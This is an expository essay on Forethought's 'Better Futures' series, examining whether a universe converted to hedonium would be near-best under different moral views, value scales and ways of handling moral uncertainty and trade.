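# Forethought's "Better Futures" series and whether a hedonium future would be eutopia

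## What the series asks, and how hedonium enters it

In August 2025, the research group Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of five essays and a supplement about how good the long-term future could be and how far short of that it will probably fall. The philosopher William MacAskill led the work. He wrote two of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*, with Fin Moorhouse, and Phil Trammell co-wrote the supplement. In the series, "eutopia" means a future close to the best one humanity could realistically get.

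Much of the argument concerns futures that look splendid but, on some moral views, lack nearly everything that matters. Hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, is an extreme case. A civilisation that took pleasure to be the only good might want to turn every galaxy it could reach into hedonium. Someone who thinks a good life takes more than pleasure may see almost nothing of value in the result. "Better Futures" does not take a position on who is right.

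People who try to help the far future have mostly worked on preventing extinction and comparable disasters. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes this problem, "surviving", from "flourishing". Surviving means avoiding anything in the near term that locks in a future of roughly zero value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems whose own existence is worth nothing. Flourishing means how good the future is if we survive, as a fraction of how good it could have been. The expected value of the future is the probability of surviving multiplied by flourishing.

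MacAskill's illustration assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as it could be, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill's own estimate of the future's value given survival is close to the one assumed here, at 5% to 10% of what it might be. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance of survival. If that chance were 10% instead of 80%, the two gains would be equal. The ratio also doesn't account for how hard each gain is to achieve. MacAskill says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it will be because flourishing is too hard to improve.

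### How the series measures a future

Saying that one future is "10% as good" as another requires a scale. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future between the two has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction has a value of 0.5. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

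This is the standard construction from expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised it for a person's preferences, and the essay applies it to what is better overall. It works only for moral views that can rank every pair of prospects and whose rankings meet some consistency conditions, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that some reasonable views don't meet these requirements, and mostly set those views aside. They also distinguish "better" from "right". You can hope for a gamble over a sure thing and still think it would be very wrong to take that gamble with other people's lives.

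A best feasible future, which scores 1, is well short of the best conceivable one. It sits at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed probability distribution, as judged by one particular moral view. So a hedonist and a believer in rich human lives can place quite different futures at 1. In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (2025, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*), a reader called OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the last 0.01%. A hedonium universe might fall in that range. If fewer than one future in ten thousand fills the universe with hedonium, a hedonist's best feasible future is something less extreme, and the hedonium universe scores above 1, perhaps far above. OscarD also pointed out that extinction after a billion pleasant years can hardly be worth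 0, and MacAskill agreed that the definition should at least have read "near-term extinction".

The series defines a eutopia, or near-best future, as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 10% to 20% is worth just as much as going from 45% to 55%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have a wide range of cultures to join. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, the natural world has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer at all. The alternative is a gamble with one chance in ten of the very best outcome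 and nine in ten that humanity dies out within a few centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their own intuitions strongly favor keeping the utopia, which would put its value above 0.1 on a scale where that extinction is 0 and the best outcome is 1. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken. One reason is size, since a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a society confined to our solar system. Not every moral view gives size that much weight. They call a view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures comes close to the best on it, and fussy if hardly any does unless people aim for the best.

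### Hedonium and the three accounts of wellbeing

A civilisation that grows large enough could still miss eutopia by filling the galaxies with the wrong thing, and hedonium might be such a thing. The series credits the term to Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which is about extremely efficient computers that could run emulations of animal nervous systems. Shulman asked whether a joule of energy would produce as much pleasure on hardware built for pleasure as it would produce pain on hardware built for pain. He called the pleasure hardware hedonium and the pain hardware dolorium, and by default he expected the two rates to be equal. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Hedonium*, also lists the looser word "utilitronium", which can cover whatever a utilitarian takes to be the ultimate good, including satisfied preferences.

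Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, points out that hardware built to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources need not produce intense pleasure. If a vast number of mild pleasures takes fewer resources than a few ecstasies with the same total, then hedonium would consist of mild pleasures. Knutsson also doubts that there is a definite quantity to maximise. Some philosophers propose the just noticeable difference as the unit of pleasure, but a machine that accumulated many of these units might strike people as having no more pleasure, in the sense that matters, than an ordinary happy human. He compares asking what produces pleasure most efficiently to asking whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride. This doubt doesn't show that hedonium is impossible, but anyone who calls a hedonium universe the best outcome needs to explain what the hardware is supposed to maximise.

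If someone can give that account, whether hedonium is worth making depends on what makes a life go well. Forethought's essay uses the three main answers in moral philosophy. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience counts. Objective list theorists think that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty count too. Preference-satisfaction theorists think that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want.

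At present, people in all three camps give much the same practical advice, because money, education and health help with almost any aim, and people usually want and enjoy the things on the objective list. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this agreement to our circumstances. In a footnote, they add a reason not to rely on it. Each theory had to fit the same everyday intuitions to become popular, but theories that agree on those cases can diverge widely on others, just as many different curves can pass through the same few points.

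A civilisation able to design minds is far outside those points. It could build blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody, or beings whose every wish comes true but who feel almost nothing. *Convergence and Compromise* describes how the two ideals could diverge gradually. Early on, a hedonist and a believer in preference satisfaction both want to cure disease. As each gets better at producing exactly what they value, the hedonist's ideal life may start to look like undifferentiated bliss with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. By then, what the hedonist counts as an improvement could make things worse by the other's standards.

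In the passage closest to hedonium, Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss "but without meaningful autonomy or growth". Forethought suggests that on an objective list view, you might think this future loses almost everything of value. It also considers the reverse case, in which people live rich lives of striving, achievement, understanding and friendship. If conscious experience is all that matters, those lives could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have run happiness machines instead, even if nobody living them felt that anything had gone wrong.

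The passage's case against the machines is missing a premise. Objective list theorists normally count pleasure as one of the goods. If the goods simply add up, the enormous amount of pleasure in a universe of bliss could outweigh a smaller amount of every good. To conclude that almost all value is lost, rather than just some, you have to hold either that bliss is worth little without autonomy or growth, or that the same resources can produce vastly more value through other goods than through pleasure. Many people would accept one of those claims, but someone can reject hedonism without thinking hedonium is close to worthless.

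The essay also raises a separate worry about repetition. The future might consist almost wholly of identical lives optimised for wellbeing. Each life could be full of friendship and discovery, but if diversity of life matters morally, such a future could still lose almost all its value. The same objection applies to hedonium, because whoever found the most efficient pattern would have good reason to copy it. A person could therefore be a hedonist about what makes each life good and still object to a universe of copies. MacAskill's 2026 theory of value starts from the importance of variety.

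MacAskill and Moorhouse don't try to settle these disputes. They present them as cases where there is often no safe option, meaning no choice that most reasonable moral views would rate as great. In the launch post, MacAskill says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and he is wary of proposals built on a narrow conception of the ideal, given how much harm some utopian movements did in the twentieth century. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those are. Few conceptions of the ideal are narrower than hedonium, so this caution counts against trying to build it now, even if it would be the best outcome.

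### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a single flaw could remove most of a future's value, because the factors that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. They draw an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good health, close relationships and plenty of money who also suffers from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to those for whom everything goes well. In one of their numerical examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

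Forethought's essay illustrates the general case with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of N independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 0.5^N. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, the 75th-percentile future has a value of 0.034, and the 99.9th-percentile future has a value of 0.48.

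The essay treats that 0.48 as the best feasible future, although its formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is roughly 0.64 in this model. By that definition, a mostly-great future needs a score of at least 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach that score, and about 0.03% qualify as eutopias. With the looser 99.9th-percentile standard, the mostly-great share rises to around 1.5%. These three shares are not in the essay but are new calculations from the model's assumptions. The model isn't evidence about the actual future, since nobody knows how many factors there are or how they are distributed, but it does show how quickly good outcomes become rare once the factors multiply.

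If the model's five factors are scale, pleasure, freedom from suffering, autonomy and variety, we could generously give a hedonium universe 1 on everything except variety, where it gets 0.01. Its average score is then 0.80, but its value is 0.01, less than 2% of the best feasible future. If variety is removed from the list, the same universe scores a perfect 1. The arithmetic can't be used to decide whether variety belongs on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, already has this multiplicative form, because a cosmically large future has almost no value if the wrong kind of being fills it. For a total utilitarian who is also a hedonist, the right kind of being is whichever one yields the most pleasure from the resources it uses.

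Moorhouse has warned against assuming that a future with a low score, such as one below 2%, would be bleak. Answering questions in April 2026, during a discussion week announced on the EA Forum (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*), he said that expressing value as a fraction of the best can make a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value seem barren or hollow, even though its joy and freedom would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good humanity has achieved so far. His example was a utopia of roughly the common-sense kind, but the point also applies to hedonium for anyone who counts pleasure as one good among several. On that view, the universe in the example above falls far below the best but may still be enormously better than the present world.

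In a companion post to his *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, James Brobin (2026) objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value. It multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so the result can never be less than zero. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe, deny digital beings any moral consideration or punish wrongdoers to excess, and Brobin finds it easy to imagine such a future being worse than nothing. In that case, some attempts to improve the future, such as those that increase humanity's power, could do harm. In the April discussion, Moorhouse accepted that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said he and MacAskill had set them aside to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them considers them negligible or very unlikely.

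That is a fair defence of the choice of topic, but it doesn't fix the model. The 0-to-1 scale handles bad futures well enough, and an illustrative table in the essay puts a worst feasible future at −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. The problem is that the model multiplies its factors. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a future with two atrocities could come out as good. Suffering would have to be subtracted as a separate quantity.

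Shulman himself raised a different difficulty in the comments under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. He argued that if value is the product of many fragile factors, people will still get many of them wrong after you fix one. Fixing one might multiply the value of the future by ten, but only from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. There is far more to gain, he said, in worlds where things tend to go right by default and the task is to stop a catastrophe from interrupting them. MacAskill replied that this holds if there are a hundred factors but may not if there are five. Moorhouse added that the factors needn't be independent. If they rise and fall together, the expected value of the future goes up even though no single factor does better on average. With five perfectly correlated factors, the expected product is one sixth instead of one thirty-second, and about 13% of futures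 are mostly great instead of 0.6%.

Correlation can also be negative, as it probably would be between pleasure and variety in the case of hedonium. A universe of hedonium is unlikely to come about because pleasure happened to turn out high and variety happened to turn out low. Someone would have to want as much pleasure as the available matter can yield, and achieving that would make the universe uniform.

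## Which views of value make hedonium the target

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a more precise test for whether a moral view is fussy. They imagine that humanity survives, but people work no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome because it is the best. A view is fussy if, by its standards, a mostly-great future is very unlikely under those conditions, with a probability below about 1%. The higher the probability, the more easygoing the view.

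A hedonium universe is very unlikely in those conditions, since someone would have to want it. So any view on which only hedonium comes close to the best future is fussy. To identify the fussy views, MacAskill and Moorhouse sort views by how the value humanity could achieve grows with the resources it controls.

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so twice the galaxies allow twice the value. On a bounded view, value can't rise above some fixed ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside the remaining possibilities. If value grew faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. A view on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit would share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

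### One arrangement, repeated everywhere

The most familiar linear view is the total view, which adds up wellbeing. Like every linear view, it satisfies separability at large scales, which means that things unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better. For example, you can decide what to do with one galaxy without knowing what the others contain.

This principle leads quickly to a universe of copies. Divide the reachable universe into N parcels with equal resources, each big enough that events in one have no effect on the others. The value of the whole is then

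V = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(x_N),

where x₁ is whatever fills parcel 1, and so on. Let x* be the arrangement with the highest v. If any parcel contains something less valuable, you can improve the universe by putting x* there instead, whatever the other parcels hold. You can keep doing this until every parcel contains x*. Two arrangements could in theory tie for first place, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think an exact tie is unlikely.

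The argument doesn't specify x*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could be anything from a planet with an epoch-long history to a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief, simple experience of bliss. For a hedonist, x* is whatever yields the most pleasure from a parcel's resources, which is hedonium by definition. Both hedonism and separability are needed to make hedonium the target everywhere. A hedonist who rejects separability needn't want the same thing everywhere, and someone who accepts separability but not hedonism will want copies of something else. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, the 2026 paper in which MacAskill gives up separability, mentions that some people call the result "tiling the universe with hedonium".

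Even a linear hedonist might have other uses for the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse list three in a footnote: trying to produce infinite value, trading with beings who may be simulating us, and engaging in acausal trade, which means cooperating with distant civilisations that we can't contact but whose choices we can reason about. A civilisation would try the most promising options first, so extra resources would bring diminishing returns. They leave these ideas for later work but point out that a future devoted to any of them would still have to be very unusual.

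### Why ordinary happiness falls short

Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use. For a linear hedonist, hedonium in ten billion galaxies would make the future mostly great, and a eutopia would take 18 billion. These figures assume that a hedonium universe is likely enough to count as a best feasible future. If the 99.99th-percentile future converted only a fifth of the galaxies, hedonium in two billion would be enough to make the future mostly great.

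A civilisation also has to use its galaxies well. On a linear view, a future's score is the share of resources it uses multiplied by its efficiency relative to x*. A civilisation that settled 70% of the galaxies and was 70% as efficient as hedonium would score 0.49 and narrowly miss being mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting anywhere near 70% efficiency would be very hard, because value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes follow this pattern. They think the quality of experiences does too, but their evidence for that is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought an ecstasy so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of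 his epilepsy that a person could trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss it gave him. Taken literally, this would make the bliss tens of millions of times as valuable per second as ordinary life. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either man would have made the trade.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, describe a pilot survey they ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked people to recall their most intense pleasures and pains, and to estimate how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest. Among the 97 respondents left after they removed 13 likely bots, the median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. If each step up doubled the intensity, an experience seven steps above a mild one would be more than a hundred times as intense.

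Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe the support for their hypothesis as tentative. Respondents had to remember how they once felt and express it as a ratio, which invites exaggeration and is hard for people who struggle with numbers. The two also discuss six considerations against the hypothesis, such as the possibility that natural selection favours feelings only just strong enough to prompt action. A hedonist planning a universe has a further problem, because the survey compares the intensity of experiences, while x* is the arrangement with the most pleasure per unit of resources. As Knutsson pointed out, that could be a vast number of mild pleasures.

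A more convincing reason than the survey to expect a fat tail is the number of things a civilisation could do with matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all of them have essentially no value. Happy humans do have value for a hedonist, but they need bodies, food, sleep and somewhere to live, and evolution didn't select them for happiness, so it would be surprising if they came within a factor of two of the best possible design. This is only an argument from plausibility.

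MacAskill and Moorhouse add that you don't need to be sure the distribution is fat-tailed, because if you think it might be, your expected distribution is fat-tailed. That is true, but it doesn't make mostly-great futures improbable. Suppose you are 90% sure that hedonium would yield 1.5 times as much pleasure as happy people would from the same resources, and you think there is a 10% chance that it would yield 1,000 times as much. On average you expect about 101 times as much, so the 10% chance dominates any estimate of what is at stake. But you are still 90% sure that a universe of happy people would score 0.67 and count as mostly great.

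If the ratio is large, though, linear hedonism is extremely demanding. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the hedonistic total view as their example of a narrow target, because almost every accessible galaxy has to be used for whatever is best, and the beings that produce joy most efficiently probably get far more of it from the same resources than almost any others. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, a universe full of ordinary happy people would score 0.001. Giving them more freedom, art or friendship would raise the score only by making them happier. They would have to turn just under half of their resources into hedonium to make their future mostly great.

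### Views with a ceiling

Many people find the consequences of linear views fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia by a factor of around 10^17 or more, because the reachable universe has about 10^22 stars and the utopia occupies the surroundings of only one. A ceiling on value can avoid this result, but its effect on the case for hedonium depends on what the ceiling applies to.

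The ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may well contain a vast number of alien civilisations. If A is the amount of good that exists regardless of us and x is the amount we add, our contribution is f(A + x) − f(A), where f levels off towards the ceiling. Because x is tiny compared with A, this contribution is almost exactly proportional to x, just as a short enough stretch of a curve looks straight. The last galaxy of hedonium therefore adds about as much value as the first, and a hedonist who accepts this ceiling has the same target as one who doesn't. This argument requires the amount of good elsewhere to be large but finite. If we were alone, the ceiling could matter a great deal. If the universe already contained infinite pleasure, total value might already be at the ceiling,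 in which case hedonium would add nothing.

So a ceiling probably matters in practice only if it applies to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere, and is low enough for us to approach. A view with such a ceiling also has to combine goods with bads. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish separate summing, which applies f to the goods and the bads individually and then adds the results, from joint summing, which subtracts the bads from the goods and applies f to the remainder.

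The essay's example compares a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one containing 5 units of good and no bad. We can put numbers on this with f(x) = x/(1 + x) for positive x and x/(1 − x) for negative x, which has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1. This function isn't in the essay, but it has the right shape.

| Future | Separate summing | Joint summing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | f(9) = 0.90 |
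| 5 goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The smaller, purer future is better with separate summing, and the larger, flawed one is better with joint summing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to sum goods and bads separately, but doing so makes small amounts of bad extremely important. Suppose that common-sense utopia scores at least 0.5, and that a civilisation spreads to all 10^22 stars but puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. The bads would still amount to one star system's worth. If that much good is enough to score at least 0.5, that much bad subtracts at least 0.5, and the future as a whole scores less than 0.5.

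Hedonists think suffering is the only bad. A hedonium universe might avoid it better than most, since it would contain no predators, criminals or unhappy marriages. But the hardware would have to be almost perfectly reliable, because one star's worth of it producing pain instead of pleasure would spoil the result. The standard is stricter still if there is no limit to how bad suffering can make a world. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there is a limit, because in a world already close to it, a vast amount of extra suffering would hardly count, and adding it could be worthwhile for a little happiness.

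The one-in-10^22 figure applies to a civilisation that has spread everywhere, and a small one can tolerate a far larger share of bad. If common-sense utopia contains 9 units of good, it scores 0.9 on the function above. Adding 1% as much bad lowers its score only to 0.82. The penalty depends on the total amount of bad, which grows with the civilisation if the rate of failure stays the same. Separate summing is therefore fussy mainly if humanity is likely to spread widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that is likely, but a hedonist who accepted separate summing would have a good reason to keep any hedonium project small.

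With joint summing, a hedonium future can be near-best, but a future doesn't need hedonium to be a eutopia. Common-sense utopia already qualifies with a score of 0.9, while a universe of hedonium scores almost exactly 1. The hedonist still ranks hedonium higher, but everything beyond our solar system adds at most 0.1. Trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble between hedonium and extinction would be an improvement only if the chance of hedonium were above 90%. The hedonium also wouldn't have to be pure. If 40% of the hardware produced pain at the rate the rest produced pleasure, the universe would still score almost 1, because the surplus of pleasure would still be astronomically large.

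That tolerance for suffering is hard to accept, and it leads to what MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale-tipping. If a future contains a million galaxies of hedonium and a million galaxies of dolorium, Shulman's pain-producing counterpart, that exactly cancel out, it scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the score to 0.9, which makes the whole future a eutopia despite the million galaxies of dolorium.

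In the comments under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD suggested avoiding the problem by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star system barely changes the average or the population, so the total value barely changes. MacAskill agreed, and said Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a version of this view in the philosophical literature. He also listed other problems with the view, including that it would probably make near-term extinction very good in expectation.

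This proposal would change a hedonist's target. Once the population is large, average happiness is nearly all that matters, so hedonium made of mild pleasures would do badly. Common-sense utopia might also do badly, since it would score about 0.01 if the happiest possible minds were 100 times as happy as its citizens. The reports from Russell and Dostoevsky are at least relevant here, because they concern how intense happiness can get rather than how few resources it takes to produce.

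A ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes can also favour a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. It is hard to see how the dominated option could be better for the world. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a coin-toss example that also works with hedonium. Suppose aliens will fill ten galaxies with hedonium if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds ten galaxies either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, for a total of 10 or 21. B dominates A. But our own contribution is 10 for certain under A, and either 0 or 21 under B. With the function above, A scores 0.91 and B averages 0.48. Raising B's 21 galaxies to a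 billion wouldn't change the ranking, because B's average can never reach 0.5.

*Better difference-making views*, a post on the EA Forum, may answer this objection, though scale-tipping would remain. It suggests ordering each option's outcomes from worst to best before measuring the difference. Doing nothing then gives 0 or 10 galaxies, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 21, so B makes the larger difference, as it should.

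Joint summing also makes extinction look attractive if the value of bad futures has no lower bound. On one such view, Forethought's table gives the worst feasible future a score of −10,000. A project that would otherwise produce the best feasible future is then worse than extinction if it has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of producing the worst. A hedonist who held this view would need to be extraordinarily sure that an attempt to make hedonium couldn't end in dolorium. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible subset of the possible views. The problems they identify are real, but someone who avoids them by returning to a linear view has to accept the fanatical gamble.

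### Futures that cannot be ranked

All of this relies on completeness, the requirement that a moral view can rank any two futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse call that "a very substantive assumption" and leave the question of what happens without it to future work. Without completeness, hedonium might no longer be a single, well-defined target. For someone who values both bliss and friendship but thinks there is no exchange rate between them, a galaxy of hedonium may be neither better nor worse than a galaxy of flourishing societies. The two aren't equally good either, since making the hedonium slightly more blissful wouldn't make it better than the societies. In that case there may be no x*, and the question of whether hedonium achieves 90% of the best possible value may have no answer.

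Hedonists could face the same difficulty. Knutsson's doubts about measuring pleasure suggest that there is no fact about how many mild pleasures are worth one intense pleasure. If so, there could be several designs for hedonium and no best one.

The other conditions of expected utility theory exclude some views too. Continuity implies that if one future is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Someone who thinks that even the tiniest risk of a life of torture outweighs any gain in pleasure has to reject this. They could think a hedonium universe is better than a common-sense utopia and still rank a guaranteed utopia above a gamble that almost certainly gives hedonium, with a tiny risk of a life of torture instead.

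Independence means that if A is better than B, then replacing A with B in a gamble makes the gamble worse. People who are especially averse to risk may reject it. They could agree that a hedonium universe is billions of times better than common-sense utopia and still think that a guaranteed utopia is better than a 10% chance of hedonium. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale can't represent both views together, because it defines a future's value by the gamble that would be equally good. Their strong intuition in favour of keeping common-sense utopia might therefore come from caution about risk. Someone could share that intuition and still agree with the linear hedonist about what the best universe would contain.

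## What follows if people disagree about hedonium

Nobody knows which of these views is right, so anyone making decisions about the far future has to act on some mixture of them. In Forethought's series, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who divides their credence equally between a linear view, a view with both a ceiling and a floor on value, and a view with a ceiling but no floor. On all three views, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, averaging (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533. This person should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction only if the chance of the best future is above about 53%.

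That result depends on an arbitrary choice to treat the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view. Multiplying all of a view's values by 100 doesn't change how it ranks gambles, so the views themselves don't determine how their stakes compare. Suppose the stakes are 100 times as high on the linear view as on the other two. The utopia's average value barely changes, at 0.54, but the best future's rises to 34. The utopia is then worth less than 2% as much as the best future, so a 2% chance of the best future would be worth more than the utopia.

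MacAskill and Moorhouse think it's implausible to match views by their best or worst outcomes, because those outcomes depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Matching views this way implies that the discovery should have cut the linear view's weight in everyday decisions by a factor of over a billion, which seems absurd.

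MacAskill and Moorhouse find two other methods more plausible. One gives every view the same variance in value across possible outcomes. The other compares views in pairs. The linear view and the view with only a ceiling seem to agree about how bad suffering is, and the two views with a ceiling seem to agree about how good happiness is, so all three can be put on one scale. Under both methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the other two. They tentatively conclude that linear views should get more weight, at least when every option is better than extinction.

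One of their footnotes replies that if you had to settle the weights before learning what the universe was like, a linear view would gain most from having its influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours, so it would have little influence here. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, raises another problem. If you give extra weight to a view on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, you should also consider views on which it is 100,000 or ten billion times as good. Your credence in these views probably doesn't fall as fast as their stakes rise, so the most extreme ones dominate and the expected value may not be finite. Someone who lets hedonism dominate because hedonium might be astronomically good is open to this objection.

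Hedonium's score depends heavily on how the different views' scales are matched. For someone who has 30% credence in linear hedonism and thinks hedonium is worthless if hedonism is false, a hedonium universe scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 if every view's best future counts as 1. That is well short of mostly great. If ten times as much is at stake on hedonism as on its rivals, the score rises to 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. With equal stakes, 0.3 might still be the best score available. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven views, each with a different ideal and assigning no value to anything else, aiming at any one of those ideals scores only 0.1.

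### Why reflection may not bring agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people with power are unlikely to arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it, even with plenty of time and AI advisers who reason about ethics better than any human.

"Convergence and Compromise" argues that today's moral agreement isn't much evidence that people's views will converge in the future. Hedonists and believers in preference satisfaction agree about curing disease, but their ideal lives will differ more once people can engineer lives to fit each theory. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move further apart as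 they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may not be after 100 miles.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people might choose advisers who share their worldview, as politicians do, or ignore advice they find alien. Wealth might help, because people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest of their wealth on moral aims. But some selfish desires have no limit. Forethought's example is a person who wants 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. That person might fill a galaxy with something close to hedonium without caring about the good.

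The main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth may well seem very strange to most people. If believing something is right necessarily motivates you to do it, as some philosophers think, then people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth. If it doesn't, as others think, everyone could come to agree that hedonium is best and still not make any.

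If there are no such facts, the best future for you might be the one you would want after ideal reflection. But you have to decide what counts as ideal, including how much weight to give your first intuitions and a theory's simplicity, and how far reflection may take you from your current values. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people who make these choices differently should reach the same view.

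Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, might not agree on a mostly-great future. They would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it, and which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. There may be a vast range of experiences that no human has had. Derek Parfit argued that the pleasures of quenching an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy share no distinctive quality. If he is right, there is no obvious way to extend the concept of pleasure to minds very unlike ours.

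You could define pleasure by attraction, so that the best experiences are the ones a mind is most strongly driven to seek. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people value some experiences they aren't drawn to, such as leaving their comfort zone, and that addicts can crave things they don't value. So "hedonium" means whatever scores highest on a particular hedonist's account of pleasure, which may not be what other hedonists want. If value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, a second hedonist could easily value the first's hedonium less than half as much as their own, and so wouldn't consider a universe full of it even mostly great.

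Hedonists would be more likely to agree if goodness were a property of experiences that we perceive directly, so that having a good experience tended to convince you it was good. People pursuing their own happiness might then converge on the same experiences even if they didn't care about morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident in it. They add that the best experiences might be so alien that a human couldn't have them and remain the same person, in which case self-interest would give people no reason to create them. People might also, perhaps reasonably, prefer not to become machines for producing pleasure.

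### What trade can and cannot do

People who never agree on values can still make moral trades, in which each gives up something they care about less in return for something they care about more. For example, Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

The largest gains come when one side is easily satisfied. Forethought describes a society in which most people hold common-sense views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy we can reach. If the utilitarians are hedonists, they can fill those galaxies with hedonium. The utilitarians give up only about one 20-billionth of the resources, and the majority loses almost nothing it cares about, so both sides get close to their best possible future. The deal could work even if the utilitarians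 started with little power, provided the majority doesn't object to what happens in distant galaxies. If the majority sees hedonium as a desecration rather than just a waste, the utilitarians would have to concede more.

Advanced technology should make such deals easier, since AI delegates could find them and enforce the contracts. People might also trade because they care about different places, want things at different times or have different attitudes to risk.

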